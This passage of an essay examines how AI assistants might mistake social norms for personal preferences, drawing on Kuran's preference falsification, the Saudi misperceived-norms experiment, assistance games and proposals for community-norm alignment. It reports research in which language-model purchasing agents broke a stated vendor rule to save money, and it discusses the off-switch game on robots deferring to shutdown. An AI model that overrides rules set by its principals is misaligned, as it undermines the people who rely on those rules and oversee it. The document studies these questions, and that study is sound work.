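Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. The private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, it is a number x between 0 (for the government) and 1 (for the opposition), and the person chooses a public position y to maximize

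reputation(y) + integrity(1 − |x − y|)

Reputation is what a person gains or loses from others by taking a side, and it increases with the number of people on that side. Integrity increases as the person's public position gets closer to their private one.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (government) to 1 (opposition), everyone's private preference is 0.9. Backing a side adds 1 plus 4 times the share of people expected to back it, for reputation, and 2 × (1 − |x − y|), for integrity, where x is the person's private preference and y is the side they back. Someone who expects everybody else to support the government gets 5.2 from supporting it and 2.8 from opposing it. If everyone expects this, they all support a government that nobody likes. If they come to expect more than 30% to back the opposition, opposing the government becomes the better choice, and everyone stops supporting it even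 though their private preferences haven't changed.

An observer who took the public support at face value would have predicted stability. Kuran cites a CIA study from September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, that found the Shah's position very secure. Khomeini, who led the revolution, also privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran explains the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 the same way in *Now out of Never* (1991).

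The surprise is only indirect evidence of hidden preferences, because private opinions may also have changed quickly. What people say after a revolution doesn't settle the question either. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters changed sides as his defeat became likely, so some support for the new regime was probably insincere too. A better test would measure private opinions first and then see whether people's behavior changes when they learn what others privately think.

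### What Saudi men thought their neighbors thought

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, ran such a test on women's work outside the home in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say, by custom, on whether their wives take a job.

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and organized them into sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The term covers cases where most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others don't share it, and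 cases like this one, where people underestimate how many others do.

Bursztyn and colleagues then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every participant chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men back and reached 381 whom they could match to their earlier answers.

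| Outcome | Men who saw no figures | Men who saw the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% (could be chance) |
| Average guess of neighbors' support | 44% | 57% |

Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated the others' support, and changed little among those who had. This is what one would expect if beliefs about others were holding men back, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

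The men might have claimed to support women's work because it sounded respectable. To check, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. Some answered directly, and 82% of them said they supported women's work. Others said only how many statements on a list they supported, without saying which. By comparing answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work, the researchers estimated support at 80%, so there is little sign that men were hiding their real opinions.

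A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either making calls from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Of those who received no information, 18% chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men supported women working raised that share by 15 percentage points.

These results don't show that most of the men wanted their wives to work. Men who said that women should be allowed to work were giving an opinion about a rule, and 68% of the men who saw the true figures still preferred $5. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found very different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. Misperception is probably only one of the reasons so few women worked outside the home.

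### What the first mistake costs

A learner that treated the men's choices as purely personal preference would have predicted the same 23% sign-up rate after they saw the figures. The figures may have changed some private opinions, but they raised sign-ups by a similar amount among men who already supported women working, so persuasion is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

The mistake also distorts estimates of welfare. Suppose a job outside the home would raise a woman's welfare by 3, but she stays at home because she expects disapproval that would lower it by 4. An analyst who reads her choice as taste concludes that the job would leave her worse off by 1. If the disapproval she would actually face would lower her welfare by only 1, the job would leave her better off by 2. In the Saudi case, the choice may not even be the woman's. When a husband keeps his wife at home because he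 misjudges his neighbors' views, the learner could record his mistaken guess as her preference.

A learner can also help keep an unwanted norm in place by presenting people's behavior to them as their preference. In the national Saudi survey, 82% of the men supported women's right to work outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who did. An assistant that learned only from behavior might tell a man that families like his prefer women to stay at home. He would then have more reason to believe that his neighbors disapprove of women working, and if his wife stayed at home, the assistant would count that as further evidence for its claim. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't test the effect of telling men the 4% figure, so this effect is an inference. But the same thing happens in Kuran's model, where a poll of public positions would show unanimous support for the government and so discourage people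 from opposing it.

### Public likes as evidence of taste

Recommender systems often infer tastes from behavior that other people can see. Until June 2024, anyone on the social network X could see which posts a user had liked. Fortune (2024) reported that when X made likes private, it told users that liking more posts would improve their personalized feeds. X's head of engineering said that public likes discouraged people from liking "edgy" content because they feared retaliation or wanted to protect their image, according to *X makes likes private to protect users* (Dawn, 2024). If so, X's recommender system had been learning partly from what users were willing to be seen liking.

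The distortion may have been small. *When "Likers" Go Private* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts before and after likes became private, focusing on content that could damage the reputation of someone who liked it, such as posts by partisan accounts. Likes for this content did not detectably increase relative to likes for safer accounts, or relative to reposts, which stayed public. In a separate survey, 203 users reported being slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but not enough to raise the average likelihood significantly.

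Elon Musk, X's owner, had reported a "massive increase" in likes, which is hard to reconcile with these results. People may have been less worried about public likes than X assumed, or their habits may not have changed when the risk disappeared. Either way, a behavior can be visible to others without badly misrepresenting what people want.

*Disentangled Modeling of Preferences and Social Influence for Group Recommendation* (2025) describes a recommender that models preferences and social influence separately. This should help distinguish norm-following from preference, but social influence is broader than norms. Someone may watch a film because a friend with good taste suggested it, without thinking that anyone ought to watch it.

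### When a taste becomes a rule

It is also easy to mistake preference for norm-following. Bossert and Suzumura allow a norm to forbid any options on any menu, as long as at least one remains. An analyst can therefore explain any choices by claiming that the norm forbade everything the person didn't choose, and that the person was indifferent between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend this. Their method is for adding a norm to a model of choice, and can't be used to find out whether the norm exists.

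If a guest never takes an apple because she dislikes them, an observer might wrongly infer that guests aren't allowed to take apples. Because a norm applies to the whole table, this mistake could also deprive guests who love apples. The false rules in the orchard and the habits that language-model newcomers copied were mistakes of this kind.

Such a rule can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose an office assistant orders lunch for ten people, eight of whom choose vegetarian meals because they like them. The assistant infers that the office has a vegetarian rule and stops offering meat. The other two lose an option that nobody had agreed to remove, and all ten now eat vegetarian meals. A new employee may then conclude that colleagues disapprove of meat. If enough people believe this and act on it, the mistaken rule will become a real norm. The assistant could have avoided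 the problem by continuing to offer meat and noticing that nobody objected.

### A group's behavior as a single reward

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, propose that AI systems learn a community's values by watching its members, as children do. They trained agents with inverse reinforcement learning on the behavior of 110 Latino and 190 White participants in the United States. The method learns one reward function per group, with no separate term for norms.

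Participants played a version of *Overcooked* in which two chefs made onion soup in neighboring kitchens. In the first of three one-minute rounds, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further for them. The other chef, which participants didn't know was a bot, signaled for help whenever it passed the bridge between the kitchens without an onion. A participant could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time away from making soup.

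Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The learned rewards reflected this difference. When the researchers set the value of having a resource oneself to 1, the value of the other player having it was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants.

The agents also behaved differently in six new kitchen layouts, where the one trained on Latino participants placed more value on sharing. Oliveira and colleagues then transferred the learned values to a donation game, matching onions to money by hand. In this game, an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one, and the agent trained on Latino participants gave more often. They didn't test people in this game, so it isn't known whether the two groups of participants would differ there too.

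Whether Latino participants would give as much as the agent in the donation game depends on what caused the difference in the kitchen. Suppose both groups privately value the other player's resources at 0.08, but Latino participants also follow a norm of helping people who ask, which adds 0.19. The agent's learned value of 0.27 would predict their behavior well in the kitchen, where the bot kept asking. In the donation game nobody asks, so these participants would act on 0.08. The agent would still act on 0.27 and give away more than they would, because it hasn't learned that the extra 0.19 applies only when someone asks.

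If the groups instead differ in private concern for others, the opposite mistake is to treat each group's average as its standard. An assistant that did this might push Latino users to share more than they want to and discourage White users from sharing. The group averages differed by 0.10, while the standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21, so a group's average is a poor guide to what any one member wants. The groups also differed in other ways, such as gender, which Oliveira and colleagues mention as another possible influence on sharing. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants.

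The later rounds suggest that a fixed taste isn't the whole explanation. In the second round, participants worked in the less convenient kitchen, and the bot gave onions to a random half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The learned rewards can't predict this because they come only from the first round and don't depend on whether anyone has helped the participant before. A conditional norm would explain the increase, but so would gratitude, which is a private reward. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round.

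Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behavior, not beliefs or intentions. Asking participants what they thought other players expected of them would have helped identify a norm. The paper also cites a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, which suggests that the same people can behave differently depending on which norm they think applies.

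They also warn that an AI system could learn a community's prejudices. Learning a single reward makes this worse if members discriminate mainly because they fear their neighbors' disapproval. The system would then record the pressure to discriminate as something members value, even though they might be glad to escape it.

### When the mistake is harmless

One objection is that reading norm-following as preference isn't a mistake. The dinner guest could have taken the last apple, but she preferred to be polite. Bicchieri also treats following a norm as a kind of preference, so a learner that attributes a preference for politeness to the guest has described her correctly.

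This correctly describes her overall preference, which is enough for some purposes. If a host only wants to predict whether she will take the last apple at the next dinner, a model based on taste and one based on a norm both give 12%, as long as the company, her beliefs about the rule and the number of apples stay the same. The distinction also matters less if she has internalized the norm so fully that she would leave the last apple even when alone at home. A learner that classified this as a taste would be correct about what she now wants.

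The objection is weaker when a preference depends on conditions that may change or beliefs that may be false. The Saudi men who took the gift card also preferred it overall, but some of them would have chosen differently if they had known what their neighbors thought. A model that records only the overall preference can't predict that change. It also can't show whether the norm is good for the people who follow it, because it counts their compliance as a benefit to them.

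Mistaking a taste for a norm is harmless when everyone the supposed norm covers would follow it anyway. A ban on apples affects no one at a table where nobody likes them, but the host would have to notice when a guest who likes apples arrives.

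## Whether an assistant should act on private goals or community norms

An assistant that has correctly separated what a user wants from what the user's community expects still has to decide which to act on. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book an apartment building's shared laundry room for a whole evening, and there may be an unwritten norm against booking it for more than an hour. The long booking is worth 2 to the user. If the norm is real, the neighbors rely on it when they plan their own washing, and they lose 5 in total from the booking. If there is no norm, they lose nothing.

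Let p be the probability that the norm is real. If everyone counts equally, the long booking is worth 2 − 5p on average, while booking a single hour is worth 0. The assistant should therefore comply when p exceeds 0.4. The orchard agents that ignored any rule with a probability below 0.95 would make the long booking here even at p = 0.9, at an average loss of 2.5.

| Assumption | What the assistant should do |
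|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | Comply if p is above 0.4 |
| The neighbors' costs count half | Comply if p is above 0.8 |
| The neighbors' costs count less than 0.4 times as much | Always make the long booking |
| The neighbors are all away | Always make the long booking |
| Everyone counts equally, and the assistant can ask a neighbor at a cost of 0.3 | Ask if p is between 0.1 and 0.85; otherwise act on its best guess |

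The last row assumes that the neighbor knows whether there is a norm. The assistant can then make the long booking only when there is none, which is worth 2(1 − p) on average. Compared with guessing, the neighbor's answer adds 3p when p is below 0.4 and 2(1 − p) when p is above 0.4. It adds the most, 1.2, when p is 0.4, because the two guesses are then equally good on average.

Much of the disagreement about what assistants should do is about who decides how much burdens on other people count, and whether norms should be weighed against other considerations at all.

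### An assistant that merged the two

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) built an early system that avoided choosing between group norms and user preferences by treating them as the same thing. Simulated users played the ultimatum game, in which one player makes an offer and the other can reject it. Each user was a copy of the language model GPT-4 with a policy such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant started with a random policy. After each round of games, another copy of the model read the record and rewrote the assistant's policy to match the users' behavior. The researchers ran 20 simulations per setting, each with five rounds.

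Selfish users offered nothing, while altruistic users offered everything. The assistant closely matched either kind of user after one revision. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% were altruistic, it became selfish in about 80% of the simulations and altruistic in the rest. Since it adopted a single policy in each simulation, an altruist in that group would usually have had a selfish assistant.

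Fränken and colleagues then took an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars and had it divide grams of medicine. Its offers moved strongly toward its default policy, which they had arbitrarily set to altruistic. Whether this was a mistake depends on why the users kept the money, since a norm that permits hard bargaining over money might not extend to medicine. A merged policy can't represent that reason, and neither can the single reward learned from the onion-soup game.

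### Serving the user

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed what researchers now call an assistance game, a Markov game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so a robot that learns that somebody likes coffee has a reason to bring them coffee but not to get any for itself.

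Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human also has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. If the robot infers from this that the person wants paperclips, it makes 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each to show that they value the two almost equally, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Similarly, a diner who returns trays only because of a rule could teach an assistant this by complaining on the way to the rack.

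This approach is attractive mainly because it leaves the user in charge. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would help.

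The laundry room example gives the same result. At p = 0.4, the long booking is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, so booking and not booking are both worth 0 on average. Waiting for someone who knows about the norm and counts everyone equally is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the same as asking a neighbor.

People make mistakes, which makes waiting less valuable. If the person follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1, they approve a good booking 88% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, and waiting is worth 1.0. If p is only 0.02, booking at once is worth 1.9 and waiting 1.7, so the assistant should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is boundedly rational, a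 robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

These calculations assume that the person who answers considers the neighbors' interests. A user who cares only about laundry would approve the booking every time, because it is always worth 2 to them. By asking, the assistant learns what the user wants but may learn nothing about how the booking affects others.

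An assistance game includes other people to the extent that the user cares about them. If the user weighs the neighbors' costs half as much as their own, the assistant complies when p is above 0.8. If the user also fears the neighbors' disapproval, it complies at a lower p. But if the user is selfish and nobody will catch them, the assistant always makes the long booking.

A robot could instead serve everyone at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose between options and then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. This gives each person a reason to exaggerate their preferences. The incentive is weaker when exaggerating means choosing a worse option for themselves, but the robot may still learn the wrong payoffs.

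Assistance games are becoming more practical for a single user. Earlier versions had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. But better inference about what the user wants doesn't help the people around that user.

### Filling the gaps in an instruction

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment (consistency with the operator's goals) from social alignment (consistency with society's goals). An assistant that serves the user within the community's norms might achieve both.

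*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the best argument that this is also what the user needs. In its example, a robot gets a reward for each box it moves across a room, and a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because if she broke it she could be sued, lose future customers and feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

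Both sides benefit from these terms. The customer doesn't have to foresee every hazard, such as a broken vase, and the mover knows that the contract doesn't require anything unreasonable, such as finishing the job after the customer has locked her out. Similarly, the person who asked for the laundry room probably didn't want it if getting it would start a feud with the neighbors.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes that the robot predict which actions the community would treat as wrong and count that prediction as a loss. Norms vary too much between places and situations to program a list of them into the robot.

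An assistant that treats breaking a norm as a loss may still break it when other goals outweigh that loss. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve language models acted as purchasing agents. Their instructions included a rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from vendors with an environmental certificate. When the instructions said that regulation "requires" this and no other goal conflicted with it, most models always complied. When a manager asked them to save money, they often broke the rule. The models mentioned the rule in their reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they rarely broke it out of ignorance.

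Telling the models about the penalty for a violation also made them comply less. Perhaps it led them to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. A firm limit would prevent this, but only for rules that somebody has written down.

*Aligned with Whom?* also points out that existing norms may not cover harms that new AI capabilities make possible. For example, an assistant that books every free evening in the laundry room within a second of it opening up might break no rule, because no tenant had ever been able to do that.

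### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree to. It rejects preferences as the target, whether the user's or everyone's combined. Preferences change, depend on other people and can adapt to oppressive surroundings, so satisfying them may not be good for the person who has them.

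The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best. It pays attention to the values behind a request and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. It still learns the user's preferences, but the standard determines how it uses them.

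Part of the argument for community norms is that developers already rely on norms in training. The people who rate chatbot answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it. They are applying a standard for assistants, even though developers describe the result as learning human preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this point and adds that training captures the raters' judgments at one moment, while users and the world keep changing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to other roles, so that a tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator would have to be impartial.

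Agreement can also give a different answer from counting preferences. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, so a tally would allow it. People who took intellectual property seriously might agree to give copyright holders a veto. In the apartment building, the tenants could agree that assistants may book only one hour on busy evenings. An assistant would then not have to know that the booking benefits one person by 2 and harms the others by 5.

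One objection is that people won't agree on norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that developers can often work out what people would agree to, that people can use separate systems when these barely affect anyone else, and that it is easier to agree on rules than on a scale for comparing everybody's interests. These replies are reasonable for low-stakes cases such as sharing a laundry room, but weaker when a system could do serious harm and people disagree about the harm itself. Whoever works out what people would agree to then has much of the power that the agreement was supposed to share.

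### Taking part in a community's norms

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that AI agents should be able to work out a community's norms as they go, comply with them and help enforce them. They argue that no fixed set of values or rules will be enough, because norms are incomplete and keep changing.

The essay separates competence from compliance. An agent is competent if it does almost as well for the person it serves as an agent that already knows the norms and sanctions. The fewer punishable acts it commits beyond those of an agent that follows the group's norms, the more compliant it is. A laundry assistant that discovers nobody checks the booking log could be highly competent and still break the norm every week, so developers need to measure both.

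The case for enforcement is that communities depend on ordinary people refusing to deal with rule-breakers. Suppose a supplier would gain 10 by ignoring a court order but lose 1 for each of the 15 buyers who would leave as a result. The supplier obeys because it would lose more than it gained. If six of those buyers are replaced by AI agents that buy from the supplier whether or not it obeys, it would lose only 9, and ignoring the order would become profitable.

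Agents would often need help working out what the community's norms require. In one of the essay's scenarios, a local official urges a store's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions, which would convene citizens and experts to write standards, publish examples and answer agents' questions in real time. Stores could set one up voluntarily through a trade association. A government could run one for matters that a community doesn't leave to individual choice, with members chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI companies.

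It seems premature for AI agents to enforce informal norms. Li and colleagues and *Reading the Room* found that language models often miss unstated norms or confuse them with habits, even when sanctions are public and immediate. Obeying a false rule mostly inconveniences the agent's own user, but enforcing one penalizes other people, and other agents may then take the penalty as evidence that the rule exists. An institution that agents could consult would reduce this risk, but it would never rule on most informal norms, such as how long to use a laundry room. For now, it would be safer for agents to enforce only norms that such an institution has confirmed.

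### Richer models of values and norms

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to how developers usually represent what people care about. A list of preferences looks the same whether somebody puts work before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Written principles contain more information but don't specify how they fit together. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing or explaining the material.

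They propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value or norm and how values relate to one another, but not which ones people should have. For example, a system might accept something as a norm only if it has the right connection to what a community practices and accepts, which would exclude mere trends. They suggest the norm-augmented Markov game, the framework behind the orchard learner, as one tool.

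Their most developed example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. Participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion, and a language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in that decision. Some who at first wanted to quote the Bible came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged which of these considerations would make a person wiser in that situation, and the researchers used these comparisons to find the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair.

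That is good evidence that people accepted the process, but weaker evidence that the result captured what they cared about, because an interviewer that treats a religious answer as a slogan may coax people toward something vaguer that nobody objects to. Edelman and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

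### Norms that do harm

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant to find a buyer for a house in a neighborhood with a norm against selling to members of a minority. An assistant that serves only the user will discriminate if the user is prejudiced or afraid of the neighbors. An assistant that also follows local norms may do worse, because it could discriminate even when the user doesn't want to. Its defenders can reply that the neighborhood belongs to a larger community whose laws forbid discrimination, but that reply applies only where such laws exist.

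The laundry-room calculation would also mislead the assistant, because it counts the neighbors' losses but not the rejected buyer's. Including the buyer helps, but if enough neighbors are prejudiced, their combined displeasure could still outweigh one family's loss of a home.

Standards that everyone affected could accept handle this case best, because the rejected buyers would also have to accept the norm. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) sets a related limit, under which users may steer an assistant toward their own values but may not use it to harm others severely or permanently. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reaches a similar result by assuming a democratic community that recognizes everyone's equal worth. The result depends on that assumption, because an agent that can predict what a community will punish doesn't thereby have a reason to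 refuse to follow the norm.

Rules that protect people can also do harm. Edelman and colleagues describe AI moderators that ban minority users for using slurs their groups have reclaimed as part of their identity. If a moderator checked whether it could justify the ban to those users, the check would show that the rule was never meant for them.

### Norms that members privately reject

If only one in five neighbors minds long bookings, the harm to them may be 1 instead of 5. The user's gain of 2 then exceeds the harm, even if the norm certainly exists. But neighbors who don't mind may still complain, because each believes the others do.

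The Saudi husbands who underestimated their neighbors' support for working women were in this position. An assistant that followed a husband's current choice, or tried to avoid the disapproval he expected, would help keep the norm in place. An assistant that acted on what everyone would agree to in private would also be wrong, because it would expose the family, without asking them, to whatever disapproval remained.

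A better option is to tell the user what the neighbors privately think, as in the Saudi experiment, and leave the decision to the family. This fits the ideal of a good assistant, but it requires real survey data, because an assistant that guessed at other people's private opinions could get its user into trouble.

### Users who belong to two communities

An assistant told to follow community norms also needs to know which community's norms apply. For example, if a user's cousin asks the assistant how much the user earns, it could answer under the norms of the user's family, who talk openly about money, but not under those of the user's colleagues, who keep their pay secret.

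The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that in complex societies, some institutions decide which matters each group may govern. Under the US Constitution, for example, religious groups may shun members who dress immodestly but may not violate federal anti-discrimination law. No institution will settle the dispute between the cousin and the colleagues. When neither group would suffer much, letting the user choose is a sensible way to decide, so the assistant should ask the user.

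Existing systems handle only part of this problem. The assistant in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) learned users' changing privacy norms and followed them when it shared information with others, but it can't yet weigh several people's norms against each other.

### Users who want to follow the norm

A hungry user is fasting for religious reasons. An assistant that separated desires from norms and served only the desires would suggest lunch. This would be a mistake even in an assistance game, because the human's reward includes everything the person cares about, and this user cares about keeping the fast. Separating desires from norms doesn't show that desires are what a person really wants and norms are obstacles.

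Suppose the same user asks for a restaurant at mid-afternoon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows a person's values to take priority over an immediate request, so the assistant might mention the fast. If the user still wants to eat, it seems the assistant must find a restaurant to respect the user's autonomy.

Another user may fast only because relatives are watching, which the assistant could find out by asking in private.

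### When a rule's purpose requires breaking it

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* changes the vase example so that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and the only quick route goes through the vase. An assistant with a fixed rule against breaking things would take too long, but one that predicts the community's reaction would knock the vase over, because nobody would blame it. In a further version, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely, so the assistant has to know what this community believes.

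A rule's purpose can justify allowing something the rule forbids or forbidding something it allows. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* describes a place that only emergency vehicles may enter. An ordinary car carrying medical staff might be an acceptable exception, while an emergency vehicle might have to stay out if its driver is making a social visit.

*PAVE* (2026) builds this kind of judgment into simulated agents. A language model estimates how strongly others expect an agent to follow a rule, how much the agent would gain by breaking it, and whether the situation justifies breaking it. Only an immediate threat to safety, an escape from harm or a genuine emergency should get a high justification score. These conditions cover the trauma patients but miss many everyday exceptions. If the laundry norm exists to give everyone a turn, and everyone has already had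 one, a tenant could reasonably use the room for longer even when there is no emergency.

Users might also invent emergencies. Suppose breaking a rule has a value of 50 in a real emergency and -5 otherwise. The assistant should then break it whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 5/55, or about 9%. If users learn that such weak evidence is enough, more of them will make false claims, and the share of true claims may fall below 9%. The assistant would then have to refuse everyone, including people in real danger. The community could avoid this by having assistants act on such claims immediately and check them afterwards, as long as the penalty was large enough that users wouldn't gain by lying.
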